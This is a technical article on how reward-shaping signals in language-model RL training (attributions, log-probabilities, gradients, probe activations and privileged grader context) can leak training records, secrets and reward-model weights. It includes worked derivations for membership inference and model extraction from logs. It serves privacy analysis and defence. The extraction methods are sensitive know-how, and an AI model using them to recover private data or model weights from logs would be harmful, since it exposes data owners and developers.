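# How internal model signals used for reward shaping can leak training data and model secrets

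## What a reward-shaping pipeline records and who can read it

During the reinforcement learning stage of training, a language model writes responses, a scorer gives each one a rating called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. A response can be several thousand tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), and a single reward gives little information about which of them contributed to it. Some developers therefore shape the reward by using internal signals to spread it over the tokens. These signals can be any quantities from inside a model or its training run, such as hidden activations, losses, gradients, the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, and attributions, which estimate how much each token contributed to an output or a reward.

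A reward-shaping pipeline is the set of programs that generates responses, scores them, distributes each score over the parts of the response and updates the model. These programs derive their signals from particular training examples and a particular model, and they keep many of the signals in logs and dashboards that people and other programs can open. Researchers have studied whether a reader could work back from such signals to the training data or the model's secrets, but mostly for related signals, such as explanations of image classifiers. They have hardly studied reward attributions themselves, so much of the answer has to be inferred.

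### From a prompt to an update

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a customer guide to a training service the company is now winding down, describes a loop that samples several responses to a prompt, grades each one, and updates the model. Amazon's Bedrock service runs the same loop, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. The grader can be a reward model, which is a second model that has learned to score responses, usually from human preferences, or an ordinary program that checks whether the answer is right. Training with such a program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

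In OpenAI's worked example, a fictional company called Copernicus wants a model that answers questions about its security practices. One training record consists of a question about whether the company has a dedicated security team, the expected verdict ("yes") and a reference explanation. The grader checks the verdict by string matching and has another model rate the explanation. The instructions to that other model contain the reference explanation and the entire internal security policy, which is secret. The model in training receives only the question. Material given to the scorer but not to the trained model is called privileged context, and any stored copy of the grading step may contain it word for word.

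Suppose the model writes four responses, only the first has the right verdict, and the verdict alone sets the reward. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath project, converts them into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a response scored than the others to the same prompt:

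Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives σ as √(k(G − k)) / G when k of G responses are correct. With one correct response out of four, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each. Plain GRPO assigns a response's advantage to every token in it. The next section covers methods that give different tokens different rewards.

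If k of the G responses to a prompt are correct, each correct response has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), which is 1.73 when one response in four is right, 1 when two are and 0.58 when three are. Anyone who knows the group size and sees a single advantage from a group with both correct and incorrect responses can therefore tell how often the model solved that prompt. Normalising the rewards does not hide this rate. Changing one reward also changes every advantage in the group, so *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) treats a prompt and all its responses as one private record.

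When all four responses are right, or all four wrong, σ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. The pipeline has still generated and scored those responses, and perhaps stored them, so a log can hold a full record of prompts that had almost no effect on the model.

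To make the update, the trainer computes each token's log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. It may do this for the current model, the copy that generated the response, and a frozen reference model used to keep training from drifting too far. It uses these values and the advantages to compute a gradient, the direction in which to move each model weight. For our prompt, the reward part of the gradient pushes the model towards the correct response and away from the average of the three wrong ones, so it depends on the text of all four.

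### Where copies remain

| Signal | What it depends on | Where a copy can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, reference answer, grading details | The training record itself | Transcript files, completions tables, grader settings |
| Responses | The model and the prompt | Transcript files, dashboards |
| Rewards and advantages | The responses and the grader, including any privileged context | Per-response summaries, a customer's own code |
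| Token log-probabilities | The model's weights and the preceding text | Memory, replies from a training service |
| Mean reward, loss, entropy | A whole batch of prompts | Metrics files, dashboards, customer consoles |
| Gradients and optimizer state (running averages of past gradients) | The records in recent batches | Memory, checkpoints |
| Attributions and activations | The model's weights and the scored text | Memory, and any log to which a developer sends them |

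How much of this is kept after a run depends on settings that developers choose for convenience. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents an open-source trainer that, by default, records averages such as mean reward, entropy and the fraction of silent groups, sends nothing to outside dashboards, and saves a checkpoint, including optimizer state, every 500 steps. One option adds samples of prompts and responses to the log and to any connected dashboard. The documentation's example of extra logging puts the reference answers in a column beside the model's answers. Another option uploads the responses to a repository on Hugging Face's site. That repository is public unless the developer or their organisation has requested a private one or made private repositories the default.

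Other tools keep more from the start. Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs* lists the files from one run on Tinker, the company's paid training service. They include a reward summary for every response, the settings, the differences between the developer's code and its last saved version, and full transcripts with prompts, responses, grading details and reward breakdowns. By default, the transcripts cover four groups of responses. In verl, an open-source training framework, a developer can turn on tracing to a W&B dashboard, which records every sample in every round unless the developer sets a limit. A further setting, off by default for speed rather than privacy, adds the decoded text of prompts and responses.

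Training services also differ in what they return to customers. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains that Tinker customers submit token sequences with advantages and receive the model's log-probability for each token. Fireworks AI also returns per-token log-probabilities. Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* describes coarser results, including mean reward, accuracy, loss and the rate of parsing errors. Amazon's console plots reward scores, loss and accuracy as the job runs, according to AWS's *Monitor your RFT training job* (2026). The level of detail matters for privacy because a token's log-probability belongs to one position in one text, while an average over a large batch dilutes each record's contribution.

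AWS's *Prepare data for Amazon Nova models* explains that a customer can train on stored logs of earlier calls to a model, provided there are at least 100 prompts. A user's question to a deployed product can therefore become a training record and reappear in the transcripts of the training run.

### The readers, and what they could take

Engineers regularly read these logs to find out why training runs went wrong. Contractors who write graders or label responses see the parts they need for their work. Customers of a training service see whatever its interface returns. An intruder who gets into a dashboard account can see whatever its owner can.

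Outside auditors have widely varying access. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers the owner of a valuable, unpublished prompt collection who suspects that someone trained on it without permission. This auditor has the released model and an earlier checkpoint, but no gradients, optimizer state or training logs. An auditor invited in by the developer might have all of these.

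The trained model also belongs on the list. Each update carries information from the rewards into its weights, and later users can probe the model for it. A model that runs commands and opens files as an agent can read a log if it has permission.

In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies that attack models through their explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) distinguish three assets that such attacks threaten: the training records, the record being explained, and the model. In a training pipeline, the first two often overlap because the prompt being scored is usually a training record too. But a validation prompt passes through the grader without entering training, and a reward model has its own training records, the comparisons that human raters made, which are unrelated to the prompt it is scoring. Oksuz and colleagues also ask that a threat model identify the person making the query, the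 person whom the data concern and the attacker, since these may be three different people.

### Three attacks and how to measure them

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker has to say which it is. What counts as a record depends on the stage of training. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, a record is a passage of text for pre-training, a question with its answer for supervised fine-tuning, and a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response for preference training. For RLVR it is the prompt alone, because the model writes the answers.

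Reconstruction, or inversion, means recovering the content of a private record or prompt from a signal. Recovering a single hidden attribute, such as a person's sex, is partial reconstruction. Researchers measure the error of the recovered record or the share of fields they get right, but an average error can hide perfect recovery of the one field that mattered. Model extraction means building a copy of a model or recovering its parameters. Researchers usually measure it by how often the copy agrees with the original and how many queries the attacker needed.

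For all three, the quantity to measure is marginal leakage, which is the attack's score with the signal minus the same attack's score without it, with everything else held fixed. A high success rate alone does not show that the signal leaks information, because the attacker might have done as well without it. Oksuz and colleagues found that many studies change the attack algorithm when they add the explanation, which makes the difference hard to interpret.

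Average accuracy can also be a misleading measure of membership inference. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but A seriously compromises the privacy of the users it identifies, while B is useless. The better measure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of training records an attack correctly identifies while wrongly flagging very few records from outside the training set, say one in a thousand.

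Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 candidate records were in the training set. An attack with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40% has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on members and on non-members) of 60%. It flags 600 members and 3,600 non-members, so only about one in seven flagged records is a member. A second attack, with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, has a balanced accuracy of only 52%, but it flags 50 members and nine non-members, so about 85% of the records it flags are members.

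Real attacks behave like this too. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple method that classifies a record as a member of the training set when the model's loss on it is low. Against an image classifier, it reached 60% balanced accuracy. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, it identified no members, and on the 1% of images where it was most confident of membership, it was right 48% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. It was excellent at recognising non-members, but attackers rarely want that. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports a later case in which an attack called GradNorm looked competitive by area under the curve, which averages over all false-positive rates, but failed when false positives had to be rare.

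Measuring a low false-positive rate requires a large test set. With 1,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% means that one was wrongly identified as a member, so one more error would double the rate and one fewer would reduce it to zero. If an attack first selects the most vulnerable records, the number of records it covers should also be reported.

### Differential privacy

Attack results describe only the attacks that somebody has tried. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit that holds against all of them. In the form that Zhao and colleagues use, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by the addition or removal of one record, and for any set O of possible outputs,

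Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Epsilon limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small additional allowance. Let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let O be the outputs that would lead an attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left of the inequality is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can have a true-positive rate above about 0.27% plus δ. With ε = 8, the value Zhao and colleagues used in their main experiments, e^ε is about 2,981 and the inequality permits practically any true-positive rate. The added noise may still defeat real attacks at that setting, but the inequality does not guarantee this.

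A differential privacy guarantee covers whatever unit the designer chose as a record. Zhao and colleagues chose one prompt, so a person who contributed ten prompts gets a much weaker guarantee, with ε multiplied by ten. Post-processing doesn't weaken the guarantee, so anyone can run further computation on the protected output without reducing the protection, as long as they do not go back to the data. For Zhao and colleagues, the protected output is the model's weights. The raw responses and rewards exist before the trainer adds any noise, so the guarantee does not cover a log of them.

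### Five ways to obtain a signal

How an attacker obtains a signal matters as much as what the signal contains. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five paths. On the target-released path, a service returns the explanation in reply to the attacker's own query, as when a training service returns token log-probabilities to its customers. An attacker-derived explanation is one the attacker computes from ordinary predictions or a substitute model, so switching off the explanation feature does not prevent it. In secondary disclosure, a report made for someone else is shared, intercepted or stolen, as when an engineer forwards a dashboard link to the wrong person. A released global artifact is a published model or summary that explains the target's behaviour as a whole, and its owner cannot recall it. A repository of training responses left public is just as hard to recall, though it describes single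 records rather than the whole model.

The remaining path is privileged access, which covers quantities normally available only during training, debugging or the owner's own analysis, including most training diagnostics. Limiting queries does not stop someone who can copy the log file. A signal's category depends on the deployment, so the same log-probability is privileged while it is in the trainer's memory, target-released once a customer receives it, and a secondary disclosure after a break-in.

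Most of the 25 studies in the review concern explanations that a service returns on request, for images or tables of data. The review found little mature work on text or language models. In its comparison of individual attacks, the only one labelled solely as privileged-access is a membership attack on image models by Cohen and colleagues, which uses a record's influence on the model's loss for that same record.

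## How internal signals are turned into token-level rewards

Plain GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it cannot separate good steps from bad ones. If a later line happens to cancel a mistake and the final answer is right, training reinforces the mistake along with everything else. If a solution goes wrong only in its last line, training penalises all the sound reasoning before it. These errors average out over many responses because good steps appear more often in good responses, but the averaging is slow, especially for long responses.

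In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews of various enforced lengths. When they gave one reward at the end of each review, training became unstable at the longer lengths (up to 160 tokens), and the model often lost a good solution it had already found. When they spread the same reward evenly over the tokens, training stayed stable, although this adds no information about which tokens mattered.

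The model learns nothing from groups with identical rewards, and these can also become common. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model family, on mathematics problems. Within 100 steps, more than half of the batches had no variation in reward.

One remedy is to pay people to mark every step of many solutions and train a reward model on their marks, but this is expensive. The methods below instead get finer rewards from quantities that a model already computes or can compute with some extra work.

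### Attention weights

Chan and colleagues' method is the precursor of the others. It uses attention weights, which in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, set how much the computation at one position draws on every other position. They took the weights from the reward model's last layer when it produces its score, rescaled them to sum to one over the response, and multiplied each by the score. A token with a rescaled weight of 0.3 in a response that scores 2.0 gets a reward of 0.6. The reward model computes these weights anyway, so the method adds almost no computation.

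In the film review task, this method matched standard training's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. In a dialogue test with a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, an automatic judge preferred the method's responses to those from standard training 69% of the time.

Chan and colleagues also proved that the best possible model under the new reward is still the best under the old one. This is easiest to see when the token rewards add up to the original score. Each complete response then earns the same total as before, so the ranking of responses stays the same and only the timing of the reward changes. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) give similar proofs for the methods described next. The proofs apply to the best possible model, and real training may stop far from it.

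Attention is an imperfect measure of credit because a token can have a large weight without having changed the score. Attention weights are also never negative, so every token in a response gets a reward of the same sign, including the bad tokens in a good response.

### Scoring the response with parts removed

A more direct way to find out what a token contributed is to remove it and score the response again. The answer depends on which other tokens are present, and the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages over all the possibilities. For a response with n tokens, the Shapley value of token i is

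φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other tokens, and f(S) is the reward model's score when only the tokens in S are visible.

Koo and colleagues illustrate this with the response "I like apples", which scores 2.1 in their made-up example. Adding "I" raises the score by 0.3 when the other two words are masked, by 0.4 when only "like" is visible, by 0.1 when only "apples" is visible, and by 0.4 when both are visible. The formula weights these four cases by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives "I" an attribution of about 0.32. The same calculation gives "like" 0.62 and "apples" 1.17, and the three attributions add up to 2.1, apart from rounding. The program has to score eight versions of the three-word text to calculate them.

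The number of versions doubles with every additional token, so programs use approximations. SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. LIME, an alternative, fits a linear formula to the scores of masked texts and uses the formula's coefficients as attributions. Koo and colleagues use an approximation called Owen values, which considers tokens in nested groups and reduces the number of scorings to roughly the square of the response's length. A 100-token response could still require up to 10,000 scorings.

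They do not use the attributions directly as rewards. A softmax function first turns them into positive shares that sum to one:

shareᵢ = e^φᵢ / Σⱼ e^φⱼ

Suppose a three-token response has a reward of 2.0 and attributions of 1, 0 and 1. The exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 2.718, so the shares are about 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422. Multiplying these by the reward gives token-level rewards of about 0.845, 0.311 and 0.845. The middle token gets 0.311 even though its attribution is 0. Even a token with a negative attribution would get a positive share of a positive reward.

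The pipeline mixes these token rewards with the original reward, which stays on the last token. With a weight of 0.8 on the token rewards and 0.2 on the original, the rewards in the example become 0.676, 0.249 and 1.076. Koo and colleagues first set the weight to 0.8 by hand, then used Bayesian optimization to search for better weights, including weights for mixtures of SHAP, LIME and attention. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. In each of 25 trials, they trained briefly on 80 samples with one set of weights and measured the average reward on validation prompts. Each later trial started from the best model trained so far.

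Koo and colleagues found uneven gains when they trained a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model on a dataset of helpful dialogue. An automatic judge compared the trained model's responses with those it gave before reinforcement learning, and preferred the new ones 48.7% of the time with a single reward, 54.0% with SHAP rewards and 56.3% with an optimised mixture of SHAP and LIME. The average test reward was about the same with SHAP alone (5.91) as with the single reward (5.94), but reached 6.58 with the mixture. Adding attention as a third source lowered it to 5.74, below the single reward, which Koo and colleagues attributed to too few trials for the larger search. On a second dataset, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the mixture of SHAP and LIME raised the win rate from 57.6% to 64.8%, but several other combinations lowered it.

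A run of this kind can leave many masked copies of each response with their scores, the attributions, the shaped rewards, and a table of each trial's weights and validation results. The trainer uses only the shaped rewards for its update, but a developer might keep the rest to find out why one set of weights beat another.

Cao and colleagues' method, SCAR, uses the Shapley values themselves as rewards, without a softmax. "I like apples" would get 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17, where Koo and colleagues' softmax would give about 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05. The Shapley values still sum to the score, and they keep their signs. In one film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving", the token "moving" gets +4.0 and "powerful" gets +2.2, while the critical phrase gets negative rewards. Anyone with a log of these values can see which words raise or lower the reward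 model's score.

To save computation, SCAR can divide the reward among whole phrases or sentences. A parser splits the response into these units, the reward model scores versions with some units blanked out, and SCAR assigns each unit's value to its last token. A developer can again mix these values with the original reward.

Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with standard training, which uses a single reward, on three tasks. The average test reward rose from 6.86 to 9.27 for GPT-2's film reviews, from 1.60 to 4.35 for summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 6.93 to 7.31 for OpenLLaMA's responses to instructions. These scores come from the same reward models that supplied the training signal, so they could overstate the improvement. Separate language-model judges preferred SCAR's output by smaller margins, in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for instructions.

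SCAR needs a reward model that can score incomplete text sensibly. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem cannot do that, so SCAR does not apply directly to RLVR.

### One gradient in place of many scorings

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, avoid the repeated scoring. They start from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and divide each step's score among its tokens. A token's attribution is the change in the score when a null token, which carries no content, replaces it. As the null token they use the padding token, which fills empty positions and almost never appears inside a response.

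Computing this exactly would take one run of the reward model per token. Instead, they estimate all the changes at once. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient of the reward with respect to that embedding gives the direction and rate at which the reward changes as the numbers change. The estimate multiplies this gradient by the distance from the null token to the actual one:

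Iᵢ ≈ ∇R(eᵢ) · (eᵢ − e₀)

Here eᵢ is the token's embedding, e₀ is the null token's, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If embeddings had only two entries, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and an embedding difference of (0.4, 0.5), the attribution would be 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. One forward and one backward pass through the reward model produce the gradients for all tokens at once. The estimate assumes the reward changes linearly between the two embeddings, so it can be wrong when the reward doesn't.

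The final reward uses the size of the attribution and drops its sign:

rewardᵢ = R + η · R · |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ|

R is the step's score, the sum runs over the tokens in the step, and η, which Wu and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how unevenly the tokens share the reward. For example, if a step has a score of 0.8 and three tokens with attributions of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, the token-level rewards are 1.04, 0.88 and 0.88. The second and third tokens get the same reward even though the second lowered the score and the third raised it. Wu and colleagues tried a version that kept the signs, and it did worse. The trainer adds these rewards to the GRPO advantage, so a token's final advantage reflects both the final answer and the token's own influence on the step.

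On AIME24, the 2024 problems from a US contest for high-school students, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 28.8% after ordinary GRPO and 40.3% with the token-level rewards. Its average across seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 53.8%. Using a second reward model to give every token its step's score raised the average to 50.6%, and dividing that score among the tokens added the other 3.2 points. Wu and colleagues also report that, with token-level rewards, a smaller Qwen model reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy in a quarter to a third of the training steps.

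The choice of reward model mattered about as much as the choice of method. With the weakest of three process reward models, the average was only 50.0%. Wu and colleagues advise checking the reward model's judgements when training becomes unstable, which gives developers a reason to log step scores and attributions.

Each token's gradient has as many entries as its embedding, often thousands, and the program reduces it to one number when computing the reward. The program can then discard the gradient, but a debugging tool that saves intermediate values would keep it. Logging the attributions before the final step would also record their signs.

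### Rewards read from hidden activations

The methods described so far explain a reward model's score. A developer can also build the reward from a language model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and producing an output. Hidden activations often contain information the model does not express in words.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used this to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They worked with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them by web search. The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input, to predict Gemini's verdicts.

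One probe identifies claims token by token, and a second estimates the probability that each claim is false. If that probability is high enough, the model in training has to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, using activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. It comes from internal signals, but it applies to a whole retraction or correction rather than to each token.

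The full system, with the probes choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 points, only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, and 13 from errors that the corrections resolved. Inserting the corrections seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful. Much of the method's appeal is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with about $344,000 for having Gemini grade the same work.

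To train the probes, a developer needs answers, claims, verdicts and the matching activations. The activations may stay on the developer's machines, but the answers go to whoever runs the grading model.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the interpretable features inside the reward model itself. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden activation as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Many of the others correspond to something a person can name. Their reward model, SARM, computes

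r = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the end of the response and wᵢ is a learned weight. One feature, which becomes active on calculations and programming, has a weight of +0.00080. Another, for derogatory and offensive text, has −0.00083. The score therefore comes with a breakdown by feature, though not by token, and a developer can change the model's preferences by editing a weight.

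The 4-billion-parameter SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a reward model picks the better response. A conventional 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 72.5 and GPT-4.1 72.3. When Zhang and colleagues replaced SARM's sparse autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the autoencoder's features improved the score as well as explaining it.

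To name the features, Zhang and colleagues ran SARM on a preference dataset, logged the passages that activated each feature, and sent those passages to GPT-4o for a description. Their passages came from a research benchmark, but a developer who followed the same procedure with private conversations would create an index of user text sorted by topic and send parts of it to another company.

### A copy of the model with the solution in its prompt

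On-policy self-distillation needs no reward model. Zhao, Xie and colleagues use one language model as both student and teacher. The student gets only the problem and writes a response. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, and its prompt also contains a reference solution. The teacher only scores the student's response, computing the probability it assigns to the student's token at each position.

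In the simpler version of the method, a token's advantage is the difference between two log-probabilities:

Aₙ = log p_teacher(yₙ) − log p_student(yₙ)

The student's and teacher's probabilities for a token both depend on the problem and the response so far, and the teacher's also depends on the reference solution. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the token's advantage is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the advantage is about −1.39. The model can learn from a single response, even an incorrect one, without a group of responses to compare.

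Zhao, Xie and colleagues' main version compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, including those the student did not write. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, this raised the share of AIME25 problems solved in at least one of eight attempts from 82.1% to 84.1%. It also takes more memory, because the program has to hold a vocabulary-sized list at every position. For a 1,024-token response and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that is more than 150 million numbers per model. Someone who saved even a small part of this data would have a far more detailed record than the simpler version's two log-probabilities per token.

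| Qwen3 model | Before training | GRPO, best result | Self-distillation, best result | Self-distillation, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1 | 37.7 | 43.4 | 42.5 |
| 4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| 8B | 61.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 63.4 |

The figures are average accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of competition mathematics problems. Self-distillation clearly improves on GRPO for the smallest model. For the larger two, the gain is under one point when each method is scored at its best checkpoint, and self-distillation at step 100 is slightly behind GRPO's best. Its more consistent advantage is efficiency, since it used one response of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to about 16,000 tokens each.

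The privileged context can also be feedback on the student's attempt instead of a worked solution, as in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). *MulFeRL* (2026), which uses this method as a baseline, obtained that feedback from GPT-4o, so an outside service handled text from the training run.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, tested how much information the teacher needs. They replaced full solutions, which averaged 657 tokens, with a named strategy (39 tokens), a general framing of the problem (25), a category (18) or the final answer alone. In single training runs of the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the best short hint beat the full solution by 1.4 and 1.6 points, and the answer alone did about as well as the full solution. Repeats with three random seeds also favoured the framing and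 the category at these two sizes. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did best with the full solution.

So a developer worried about exposure may be able to use a much smaller privileged context without losing accuracy. But a short hint can still contain the secret. The language model that wrote the hints had instructions not to reveal the answer, yet in an audit of 1,200 problems, 1.4% of the strategy hints contained something equivalent to it. When a smaller model wrote them, the share was 4.2%.

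A self-distillation run can store the reference solutions or hints, the teacher's full prompts, the student's responses, and the log-probabilities from both teacher and student. Deleting the solutions afterwards does not remove their influence from the advantages or the trained model. The next section addresses the mathematical question of how much a reader could recover from the numbers.

### What each method creates, and for whom

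The analysis in the table is based on how the methods work. These papers are about improving either training or reward models, and they did not test who might read the signals or what those readers could learn.

| Method | Signal computed | Data it touches | Likely reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME with optimised weights | Scores of masked responses, attributions, weights for each trial | Prompts, responses, the reward model's preferences | Engineers tuning the reward, users of a shared dashboard |
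| SCAR | Scores of partial responses, signed values for tokens or phrases | Prompts, responses, the reward model's preferences | Engineers checking what the reward model favours |
| Gradient estimate | Step scores, gradients, attributions | Prompts, responses, the reward model's weights | Engineers debugging a run, anyone with its saved intermediate values |
| Probes on activations | Activations, probe scores | Answers, factual verdicts, the original model's internals | Interpretability researchers; the grading model's provider, for the text |
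| SARM | Feature strengths and weights, passages that activate each feature | Preference data, the reward model's internals | Staff editing the reward model; the provider of the model that describes the features, for the passages |
| Self-distillation | Log-probabilities from both roles, sometimes for the whole vocabulary | Prompts, responses, reference solutions or feedback | Training engineers, customers of a service that returns log-probabilities |

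## What can be proved about an exposed signal

The simplest possible reward model multiplies each token's embedding by a fixed list of weights, w, and adds up the results. If the null token's embedding is all zeros, the attribution in Wu and colleagues' formula is exactly w · eᵢ, the token's own part of the score. Let the embeddings have two entries, and let a response consist of two tokens with embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 1). A log shows their attributions as 0.6 and 0.1. Anyone who knows the embeddings can write

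w₁ = 0.6

w₁ + w₂ = 0.1

and find that w is (0.6, −0.5), which is the entire reward model. A log that holds only the total score of 0.7 gives one equation, 2w₁ + w₂ = 0.7, in two unknowns. Infinitely many pairs satisfy it, including (0.35, 0) and (0, 0.7).

If each embedding has d entries, the reader needs attributions for d tokens whose embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A repeated token adds nothing. Total scores would eventually reveal the secret too, but each response supplies only one equation. If embeddings have 4,000 entries, a reader who sees only totals needs at least 4,000 responses, while a handful of long responses might contain enough different tokens for a reader who sees attributions.

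Wu and colleagues' pipeline removes the attributions' signs and original scale before training on them. With their setting of η = 0.5, the two tokens get rewards of 1.00 and 0.75. These rewards add up to 2.5 times the score, so the score is 0.7, and the rewards exceed it by 0.30 and 0.05. The first attribution is therefore six times as large as the second in absolute value. Since the attributions also add up to 0.7, they are either 0.6 and 0.1 or 0.84 and −0.14, and w is either (0.6, −0.5) or (0.84, −0.98). Two candidates remain because the signs were removed, and one more response would usually settle which is right. The processing does make w harder to recover, since a step with n tokens can have up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ sign combinations to consider.

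Someone who knows w can also use an attribution to narrow down which token produced it. Suppose w is (0.6, −0.5) and the log gives an attribution of 0.1 for a token that has been blanked out. The token's embedding (a, b) must satisfy 0.6a − 0.5b = 0.1. Because the vocabulary is finite, that person can calculate the attribution of every token in it and keep the ones that match. If a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens had attributions spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the log kept three decimal places, about 75 tokens would match each value. The surrounding words would often rule out most of those.

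### Recovering a model from its gradients

The gradient used to compute an attribution reveals much more than the attribution does. In the linear example, the gradient of the score with respect to any token's embedding is w, so a single gradient saved in a debugging file would reveal the whole model.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this observation to a small neural network. Their network has d inputs and one layer of h hidden units:

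f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

Each unit is a ReLU, which outputs zero when Aᵢ · x is negative and Aᵢ · x itself when it is positive. The boundaries where units switch on or off divide the input space into cells. Inside a cell, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. When an input crosses one boundary, the gradient changes by wᵢAᵢ or its negative, which describes the unit that switched.

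For the network f(x) = 2 max(x₁, 0) − max(x₂, 0), the gradient at the input (1, −1) is (2, 0), because only the first unit is on. At (1, 1) both units are on, and the gradient is (2, −1). The difference, (0, −1), is the second unit's contribution. The attack searches along a random line for places where the gradient changes, halving the interval until it isolates a single boundary. It repeats this for each hidden unit. The jumps leave the sign of each vector uncertain, so the attack finds the signs by solving 2h linear equations built from the network's outputs at chosen points.

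Milli and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this recovers a network that behaves identically to the original, using on the order of h log h queries. An attacker who sees only outputs needs on the order of dh queries, because the network has dh + h parameters and each output is one number. With d = 1,000 inputs and h = 100 hidden units, the first attack takes several hundred queries and the second takes 100,000, ignoring constant factors. Milli and colleagues also showed that their method works from outputs alone if the attacker estimates each gradient by changing the inputs slightly, one at a time. So here too the richer signal mainly reduces the number of queries needed, by a factor of about d.

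The theorem requires the vectors Aᵢ to be linearly independent, so there can be no more hidden units than input dimensions. The attacker must also be able to choose any input and see exact gradients and outputs. Someone reading a training log usually can't choose the inputs, because they are responses the model wrote. Token embeddings also come from a fixed list, so they can't be moved smoothly along a line.

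Milli and colleagues then tried a less exact method on image classifiers, training a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

| Model under attack | Accuracy of the copy | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
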